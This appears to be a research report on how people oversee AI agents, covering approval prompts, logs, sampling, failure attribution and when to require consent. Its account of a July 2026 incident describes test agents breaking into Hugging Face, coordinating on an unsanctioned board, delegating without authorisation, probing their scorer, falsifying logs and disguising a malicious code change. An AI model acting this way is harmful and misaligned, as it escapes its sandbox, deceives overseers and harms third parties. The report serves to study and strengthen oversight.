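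This comparison fits the experiment but is much weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems manually, so the sessions under manual approval may include more of the work in which serious harm is possible. The rates could also be distorted because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose 20 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 300 sessions under manual approval and 800 under auto mode, because they also flagged attempts that the AI supervisor had blocked. The rates would then be 6.7% and 2.5%, although the amount of harm was the same. These numbers are invented, but the company's post does not give the counts needed to rule out such an effect.

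*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also found that people approve actions without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers may focus on the code and treat approval prompts as interruptions, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

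In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts, so this does not show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. But awareness of the danger did not ensure close review. The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample.

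### Why people miss harmful actions

Harmful actions are rare, so reading a prompt carefully seldom changes the result. Suppose the clinic company's ten agents take 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the manager asks to approve them all. She would spend her whole day reading prompts to find the harmful one, and pressing yes on the other 999 without reading them would have had the same result. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that repeated warnings get less attention over time, and that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Users of agents usually are, because they are trying to finish the task they started the agent for.

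*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects such failures to decades of research on automation. One cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. An approval prompt encourages both errors because the agent has already picked the action and the person only has to agree.

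A person who has not followed the work also loses situation awareness, the perception and understanding of what is going on. For example, a maintenance agent's request to change the stock database looks harmless to a manager who has forgotten that the ordering agents use it too. Reading the request more slowly would not help her, because it does not include that information.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge the action (some reports involved both). Many prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a script may be only a few words long, yet approving it allows everything the script does. The reports cover only cases where something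 went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate how often users catch harmful actions. They show that some users who saw a prompt still could not have given informed consent.

Even when people check, they may check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

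This experiment tested the review of finished code, not the approval of single actions, but it still suggests that a supervisor's confidence is not a reliable guide to how well she is supervising. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, several of the 12 regular AI users said they noticed their lapses only after something went visibly wrong. One began verifying answers again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A supervisor gets no such reminder if none of her agents' mistakes are visible.

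The remaining mechanism, loss of skill, takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, yet must still take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

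The evidence for skill loss is thinner than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues draw on evidence from older forms of automation, self-reports and early studies of chatbots, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures the effects of supervising agents for several years. Skill loss also cannot explain why testers did worse after 50 prompts in a single session, but it could make a supervisor slower to recognise a problem even when she is fully alert.

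### How experienced developers check their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All the developers used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

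The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits and writing standing instructions before a task, planning the task with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work. Most gave their agents small, quick tasks and preferred to review the output afterwards. That review was laborious because they had not written the code themselves, and each correction by the agent could change parts they had already checked.

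To get through it, they used four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

Each shortcut can save a lot of work, but each can miss mistakes. An agent can depart from a good plan, and a test checks only what its author thought of. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest habit, because developers then check least where they are least able to recognise a mistake. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The participant had reviewed every line and found that the code "looked legit".

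Not everyone worked this way. Another participant read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues expected the developer to know exactly what it did. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, rather than laziness. Mitchell and colleagues, in a paper Passi also co-wrote, use the same findings as evidence that oversight is deteriorating. The interviews cannot settle this disagreement because they did not measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. They also date from the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company, so they are better evidence of how people cope than of how common each shortcut is now.

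### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Data from a much larger group of users support a more favourable reading. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with about 5% for new users.

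Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval prompts to override. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in if something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both interruption rates are low, and that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

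Interruptions show that somebody is paying attention at least some of the time, but the interruption rate does not measure how often people catch harmful actions. A low rate is not necessarily a bad sign, since most turns may need no intervention. More importantly, people interrupt for many reasons. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action was not among the five reasons the company listed.

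The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. In other companies' software built on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex tasks, which are the hardest to check afterwards.

### Three proposals for what to do instead

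To make people better overseers, Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction, meaning steps that force a person to think before approving an action. The clinic company's manager might have to write down how many gloves a clinic needs before she sees the agent's order. The company could also plant known errors among the prompts and give her a break or further training if she misses them. Other measures include regular practice without AI, rotating between tasks, and ending targets that reward fast approval.

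This would take a lot of time if it applied to every action. An extra 20 seconds on each of 1,000 prompts adds up to more than five and a half hours. Mitchell and colleagues accept that attention is scarce, and they also recommend grouped reviews, automatic checks and limits within which agents may act without approval. They acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They argue that better explanations would not be enough, because people seldom read them closely and may trust a system more for having them, even when the explanations are wrong.

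Anthropic has been moving routine approvals to an AI supervisor. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the individual and team plans. It argues that a person can be in a position to intervene without approving every action. Bainbridge's irony is a reason for caution. If software handles all the routine approvals, the manager gets less practice and follows less of the work, so she may be poorly prepared when a difficult case reaches her. But the tester study suggests that approving routine commands is poor preparation anyway, because people learn to press yes.

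The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green (2021) objects to treating individual review as the safeguard. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, and training does not remove automation bias. Second, the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

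Green was writing about public agencies, before companies used today's agents, and a private firm has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. His demand for evidence applies more easily to firms. Before the clinic company's board counts the manager's approval as protection against bad orders, it could ask what share of planted bad orders she stops. It should ask the same about an AI supervisor, and also how many good orders the supervisor blocks.

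The strongest evidence is against relying on a long stream of approval prompts. The tester study, the survey of developers and the record of repeat reviewers used different methods, and all found that people approved actions with little scrutiny. For routine actions, an AI supervisor looks like the better first check, although that conclusion depends heavily on one company's test of its own product. There is little evidence that training or awareness alone helps. It is still unclear whether friction works for agents, because neither the tester study nor the surveys tried it. A useful experiment would repeat the planted commands, but show some testers only a few prompts and require others to state what they expect before each one.

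Cutting the number of approval prompts would probably help but is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, before repeated prompts had tired them.

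## What can supervisors see when many agents act at once?

An approval prompt shows one action by one agent. If an agent asks to order 400 boxes of gloves, a manager at a company that runs clinics may also need to know what the agent did before, who told it to buy gloves, and whether other agents are buying them too. Each question needs its own kind of record, because a company can log every action and still not know who asked for the gloves or how many its agents have bought in total.

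### What one agent did

The basic instrument is an action log, which records the time of each action, the tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses such logs along with real-time monitoring and agent identifiers. The options range from sparse records to detailed ones, and more informative records tend to intrude more on privacy. A line showing that an agent emailed a clinic at 10:42 reveals little private information, but it doesn't explain why the agent wrote. The full email would tell the manager why, but it might contain a patient's name.

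The legal scholar Noam Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agents can produce detailed records automatically, which makes their actions in some ways easier to inspect than people's. But the records can be very long. In an example from *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

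Someone who reads the whole log may still miss an agent's mistake, because nothing marks it. A traditional program usually raises an error where it fails. But an agent can make a bad decision early and carry on, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains, and the consequences may appear only many steps later. If an ordering agent reads "carton" as "box" on Monday, the rest of its log looks normal until the wrong order arrives on Thursday.

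### Who told it to act

An agent identifier shows which AI agent is involved in an interaction. Chan and colleagues want identifiers to cover everything an agent does, including its use of other companies' services, whereas a watermark covers only text, images or audio. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that identifiers also indicate which developer is accountable.

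An identifier lets a glove supplier see that agent 27 placed an order, but not whether anyone wanted it to. To find out, the company needs a delegation record, which traces the order back through every handover to a person. The record might show that the manager told an orchestrator to keep the clinics supplied, with a limit of 500 euros per order until the end of March, and that the orchestrator assigned gloves to agent 27. The manager can then check whether the order falls within her standing consent.

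If all the ordering agents share one login, the supplier's records show only that the clinic company bought gloves. The company also can't trace a task that one agent accepts from another outside the official channels, because no orchestrator records the handover.

Several companies may also be involved. One develops the model, another builds a purchasing agent on it, and the clinic company uses the agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the many-hands problem. They argue that rules requiring developers to disclose information, such as those in the EU's AI Act, do not adequately address responsibility spread this widely.

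### What the group is doing

Some problems are visible only in totals and patterns across all the agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 records from multi-agent systems, which found that poor coordination and flaws in a system's design did as much harm as errors by individual models. The manager could watch four group measures:

| Group measure | What might worry her | A harmless explanation |
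|---|---|---|
| Message volume | Agents send ten times as many messages as usual | They have started a large joint task |
| Shared targets | Thirty agents change the same database | The company planned an upgrade |
| Spending | Forty glove orders of 450 euros add up to 18,000 | Prices are about to rise |
| Sudden correlation | Agents that usually choose separately all pick one supplier | The supplier has cut its prices |

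Each of the forty glove orders is within the 500-euro limit, so a check on single orders would pass them all.

Correlation is informative because independent agents rarely do the same unusual thing at once. Suppose each of 50 ordering agents has a 2% chance of trying a particular new supplier on any day. On average, one agent will try it each day. If the agents choose independently, the chance that ten or more try it on the same day is about one in 20 million. Ten such orders would therefore point strongly to a common cause, though the manager would still have to find out whether it was, for example, a price cut, a bad instruction or a message from another agent.

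Software can calculate these measures without anyone reading a message, so they take the manager little more time with 1,000 agents than with ten. But to interpret them she has to know what is normal, which is hard when the agents' work changes every week. This should be much easier when the agents are not supposed to communicate at all, because the normal number of messages is then zero.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

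In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

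People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date | Signal | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team |
| June 27 | An alert about unusual network activity, which led to a test whose agents were using the board | Security responders |
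| July 4–5 | Agents' traffic made a shared internal service fail, and an alert led to signs of a break-in | Incident responders |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's public report of an attack by unidentified agents | Anyone |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to a research service | OpenAI's security staff |

On June 27, responders knew about the message board and the test behind it, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders took the compromised service offline. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents started a new board the next day.

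Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The evidence was spread across different people, and those who had seen the agents communicating did not have all of it.

A count of messages could have helped. Within three hours of the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, when the expected number was zero. But someone would have had to know where to count, because the board was inside a service that OpenAI provided for another purpose, in a store that eventually held about 20 million files and folders.

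Both companies had difficulty identifying who had acted. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the attack. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two companies compared evidence. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

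Many of OpenAI's tests and training runs had used the same credential for the shared service, so the credential alone could not identify which agent was acting. OpenAI removed that credential from new work on July 5 and 6.

The agents had also developed a chain of delegation that no person had authorised. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. An official delegation record would have shown none of this. The investigators had to reconstruct it by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

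OpenAI stopped work with the model mainly responsible and expanded its automatic monitoring. By its own estimate, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert may not be enough. Someone investigated the June 27 alert, found the cause and let the test continue.

### When agents write the summaries

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 5 tokens a second needs about 56 hours to read a million tokens, so the investigators had other AI agents read the transcripts and report what they found. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check.

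One of the analysis agents left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were summarizing. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, and gave as one reason that other agents on the message board had approved it.

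The investigators found no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one. They believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

If 1,000 agents each write a 100-word summary every day, their supervisor has 100,000 words a day to read, as much as a long novel. She will probably ask another agent to summarise the summaries. At each stage, the writer leaves out whatever seems unimportant, which may include a one-word change such as "boxes" to "cartons". An agent that misread the word is especially unlikely to mention the mistake, because its summary is based on the same misreading.

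Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their own actions can be incomplete, wrong or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. They call these explanations a poor substitute for reliable records, and want users to be able to click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. The manager could also have ordinary software take quantities, recipients and prices straight from the log, so that the most important details don't depend on how an agent describes them.

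Supervisors also need to be able to trust the log. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more successful tampering. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times before they could put events in order. A log meant to support oversight should record when each action happened and be kept where agents cannot alter it.

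### Checking a random sample

A supervisor who doesn't want to depend on summaries can read a random sample of the original records. Suppose a share p of all actions is faulty. One randomly chosen action is sound with probability 1 − p, and all k actions in a sample are sound with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one faulty action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one action in 20 is faulty, the manager needs to sample 59 actions to have a 95% chance of finding a fault. She needs 299 if the rate is one in 100, and 2,995 if it is one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about three divided by the fault rate.

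Sampling is attractive for a large collective because the sample size needed depends on how rare the fault is and hardly at all on the number of agents, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. If 1,000 agents take 100,000 actions a day, 3,000 samples are still enough for a fault rate of one in 1,000, but reading them at 20 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours.

To test whether its transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 suits this kind of question because, if missing agents wrote 5% of the messages, the sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of theirs. If they wrote only 0.1%, the chance is less than 10%.

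A sample can also reveal some faults while missing most of them. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, the collective takes 100 faulty actions a day, and a sample of 3,000 would include about three. That can be enough to reveal a recurring mistake, which the manager can then correct for every agent, but it would not reveal a single disastrous order among the 97,000 actions she did not read.

The formula also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees, and she needs more samples if she doesn't. If she caught only 13.6% of the faults she saw, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, she would need about 22,000 samples to have a 95% chance of catching one. An auditor who is not trying to finish another task would probably do better.

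Sampling single actions cannot detect harm that comes only from a combination of actions. For example, a stock database might be changed to count cartons instead of boxes, which makes an agent buy too many gloves. The change may be sensible, and an order for 400 may be normal. Neither action is faulty by itself, so p is zero and no sample, however large, would reveal the problem.

The manager might notice the problem if her sample included both actions. If she reads 3% of all actions, the chance of that is 3% of 3%, or about one in 1,100. She would then have to recognise that the two belong together, among the roughly 4.5 million pairs that 3,000 actions form. She would do better to sample whole chains of events, for example by choosing 50 deliveries and reading everything that led to each one, including changes to the database. This takes longer per sample, and it works only if the logs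 and delegation records connect the actions.

### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

Once the wrong gloves have arrived, the manager needs to find out where things went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 records of failed tasks. For each record, software has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

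In one task, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared the lists and overlooked the film in tenth place. This decisive mistake became visible at step 19, when the agents gave the answer as five films instead of six.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, published in October 2026, report the best results so far. Their method maps how later steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps backwards to their sources and forwards to their effects. It divides long records into segments and reads each in full alongside summaries of the others. The researchers tested it on Who&When and on 300 text records from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. The table shows the share of correct answers when every method used the same language model, GLM-5.2:

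| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Read it step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Repeatedly halve the record | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the original dataset, software is better at finding the agent when it reads everything at once and better at finding the step when it reads step by step, as Zhang and colleagues also found. The software has to compare the behaviour of several agents to identify the right one, but language models struggle to pick out one detail, such as a single step, in a long text. Naming the agent is also an easier test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that software can choose the wrong step and still name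 the right agent, because an agent usually acts more than once.

Accuracy depends more on the dataset than on the method. Even the simplest method finds the exact step in about 70% of the Pro records, compared with 18% of the original ones. Pro's errors were planted, so they may be easier to find, like the planted commands in Anthropic's test. The lower figures are therefore the safer guide for a supervisor. If the manager relied on DeFA's choice of step, she would correct the wrong one almost half the time. But its answer was within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of the original records, so she could use it to decide where to start reading.

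These tests also use tasks that are already known to have failed, but a supervisor often doesn't know that a task has failed. The tests also assume that there is a decisive error to find. In the case of the cartons, neither the database change nor the order was a mistake in itself, so software that looks for the earliest faulty step may attribute the failure to an agent that did its job correctly.

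### Audit, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Passi and Singh studied what people look for when they examine agents' work closely. In their fieldwork, they followed biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. They distinguish auditing after a run, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting an agent's task and limits beforehand.

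An audit has to check an agent's procedure as well as its result. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer was within the allowed margin and passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

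To monitor a different task, the lead researcher used a simple graph of the movement of a fly's two front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the lines on the graph don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. The clinic company could similarly track the number of gloves ordered per patient visit. Supervisors can spot many kinds of mistake from one such figure, and software can calculate it for every agent.

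But a good indicator can still miss a serious error. Agents in the laboratory sometimes moved data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooked this, every label shifted by one video frame and described the wrong moment, but the program still ran without errors and the graph looked plausible.

Steering can prevent only mistakes that someone anticipates. The team debated whether to give agents only a goal and the data, or also detailed instructions on the method. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run. The team also worried that if the instructions contained most of the solution, success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Similarly, a company manager who writes out every step has already done much of the work she wanted to delegate.

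The fieldwork does not measure how often such errors occur, and the scientists had an advantage that many supervisors lack, because they had designed the tasks and knew which methods were acceptable. They also needed the agents' full records to find the shortcut with the single fly. Passi and Singh advise organisations to make access to logs, rules on how long to keep them, and the right to an independent review conditions of adopting an agent. The clinic company would therefore need to negotiate these terms with its supplier before the agents start work, because the supplier may hold the only complete record after an incident.

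## Which decisions can rely on override, and which should wait for consent?

Logs and samples help a supervisor find mistakes after agents have made them. She also has to decide in advance which actions may go ahead without her and which must wait for her answer. For each kind of action, a company can estimate the average cost of both arrangements and compare them.

### An early answer from email software

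*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped arrange meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details itself.

Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. The values below are only illustrative, on his scale from 0 to 1:

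| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If the probability is 50%, doing nothing is worth 0.6 on average, asking 0.8 and acting 0.5, so LookOut should ask. With these values, doing nothing is best below 25% and acting is best above 80%.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the program should then require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves without assigning a value to each outcome, though Horvitz points out that their choice still implies such values. Similarly, a manager who requires approval for orders above 500 euros has roughly judged how much a bad order costs and how much her time is worth, even if she never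 wrote it down.

Making a service easy to stop and limiting the harm from wrong guesses, two of Horvitz's design principles, both reduce the need to ask for consent. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

LookOut had an easier task than today's agents because its user was looking at the screen, saw any mistake at once and could close the window in a second. A supervisor of many agents may not notice a mistake for hours, may be unable to reverse it, and may approve a harmful action even when an agent asks first. A rule for when agents should wait for consent has to account for all three possibilities.

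### A rule for agents

Consider an online retailer whose agents change prices and pay suppliers. For each kind of action, the retailer estimates seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is unwanted |
| L | Loss if an unwanted action stands |
| c | Cost of asking, including the delay |
| q | Catch rate of the person who answers |
| m | Chance that somebody notices an unwanted action in time to undo it |
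| s | Share of the loss that undoing it recovers |
| u | Cost of undoing it |

If the agent asks first, the retailer pays c every time. It also loses L whenever the action is unwanted and the reviewer lets it through. The average cost is

c + p(1 − q)L

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the retailer pays nothing as long as the action is wanted. When it is unwanted, the retailer loses L, but if somebody notices in time, it recovers sL and pays u for the repair. The average cost is

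p(L − msL + mu)

Asking first is therefore cheaper when

c < p[(q − ms)L + mu]

Asking prevents a share q of the loss and override recovers a share ms, so the important quantity is the difference, q − ms. If repairs are cheap, asking can be worthwhile only when q is larger than ms. The retailer can compare the two without knowing how often its agents make mistakes or how much those mistakes cost.

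Suppose a price change and a payment each have a 2% chance of being unwanted and a possible loss of $10,000, and the reviewer catches half of the unwanted actions.

Staff have a 90% chance of noticing a wrong price in time. Restoring the old price and cancelling the orders recovers 95% of the loss and takes $50 of work. Override therefore recovers 85.5% of the loss on average, compared with 50% for asking. The right-hand side of the rule is 0.02 × [(0.5 − 0.855) × 10,000 + 45], or about −$70. The cost of a request can't be negative, so asking is never worthwhile here.

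But the retailer cannot get back a payment sent to the wrong account, so s and u are both zero. The right-hand side is then 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100, and asking for consent is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the catch rate is only 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's testers, the limit falls to about $27.

The result for price changes depends on the assumption that nobody watches an action after approving it. If staff keep watching just as closely, asking for consent adds a second chance to catch the mistake and is worth up to pq(L − msL + mu), which is about $15 for the price change and still $100 for the payment. People probably watch less closely once somebody has approved an action, so the true figure for price changes may lie between the two results.

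Sometimes neither override nor consent is good enough. Even after a review, the payment carries an average loss of $100 at a catch rate of 50%, or $173 at a catch rate of 13.6%. If the retailer would gain less than that from the payment, its agents should not make it.

### What one more request costs

A minute of a reviewer's time may cost only a dollar or so, but human review can cost more in total than running the AI model. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's processing. Pan notes that the shares will differ for other kinds of work.

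A request also delays the requests behind it. In the simple queue model, if a manager who can answer 30 requests an hour already receives 20, one more adds 18 minutes of waiting in total, 6 for the agent that asked and 12 for the others. If she already receives 27 an hour, one more adds 3 hours and 20 minutes, of which the agent that asked waits only 20 minutes. Because the total delay depends on how busy the manager is, a request may be worth making only when she is less busy.

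Extra requests can also lower the catch rate. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 prompts. If fatigue explains the drop, a review of the retailer's payment is worth $34 early in the session and $10 later.

An unnecessary request can therefore do harm. Suppose the retailer's reviewer checks ten payments a day and catches half of the unwanted ones, preventing an average loss of $1,000 a day. The retailer then adds 90 daily requests about price changes, and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 13.6%, which prevents only $272 a day. Each new request costs the retailer about $8 in unwanted payments that the reviewer misses, plus the time to answer it. The size of the fall is an assumption, but any fall would increase losses, and the retailer would not see the increase by looking only at the new requests.

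### Five things to ask about an action

Few companies can estimate all seven quantities, but most can find out whether an action is reversible, whether somebody will notice it in time, whom it affects, whether it changes the agents' powers, and whether people disagree about the right result.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on its consequences as well as the command. An agent can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but if it emails a patient's test results to the wrong person, it cannot undo the disclosure. The case for requiring consent is strong when undoing an action would recover little and the reviewer has a reasonable chance of catching the mistake.

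A reversible action is still dangerous if it does harm before anyone checks it. If the retailer ships orders two hours after a wrong price appears and staff check prices every eight hours, they will catch only about a quarter of the mistakes in time. With m at 25% instead of 90%, asking about a price change is worth up to about $53, even though the change is just as reversible. Checking prices every two hours might be cheaper than asking each time.

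The number of people affected matters because the loss grows with it, and because the person who approves an action may not be the one it harms. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a case in Melbourne in which a man asked an agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's place and could not restore it. The man moved up the list, so a rule that counted only his losses would have allowed the action. L has to include losses to people outside the company, who usually have no way to override its agents.

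Some actions do no harm themselves but make later ones more dangerous. If the retailer relies on override for its agents' price changes, it loses an average of about $30 per change. If someone switches off the log that lets staff notice wrong prices, the average rises to $200, which adds about $170,000 over 1,000 changes. Raising a spending limit, giving an agent a new password or allowing it to start other agents can have a similar effect. The retailer should judge these actions by everything the agents could do afterwards.

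Finally, people may disagree about what a good result is. If a staff shortage forces one of the clinics to cancel half its appointments, it could give priority to the sickest patients, those who have waited longest, or those who would lose a day's pay by coming back. A reviewer can't catch the wrong answer because the patients disagree about which answer is wrong, so p has no clear meaning. Someone entitled to make that choice has to make it, though they may be able to do so once, by setting a policy that agents then apply.

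The table applies these points to the clinic company. It assumes the company has working backups and the manager looks at the log every day.

| Decision | Rely on | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare glove prices on suppliers' websites | Override | It changes nothing outside the agent's notes |
| Edit a separate copy of the booking software | Override | The company can discard the copy |
| Order gloves from a named supplier, up to 500 euros | Override, under standing consent | The supplier takes back unopened boxes |
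| Send a patient the usual appointment reminder | Override, under standing consent | Staff can correct a wrong reminder by phone |
| Pause an ordering agent that is behaving strangely | Override | Waiting could do more harm than a needless pause |
| Install new booking software at every clinic | Consent | A fault would stop all the clinics at once |
| Order anaesthetic from an unknown supplier | Consent | A bad batch could harm patients before anyone notices |
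| Pay 20,000 euros to a new bank account | Consent | The company may never get the money back |
| Email every patient about a possible data leak | Consent | Nobody can unsend it, and a false alarm would frighten thousands |
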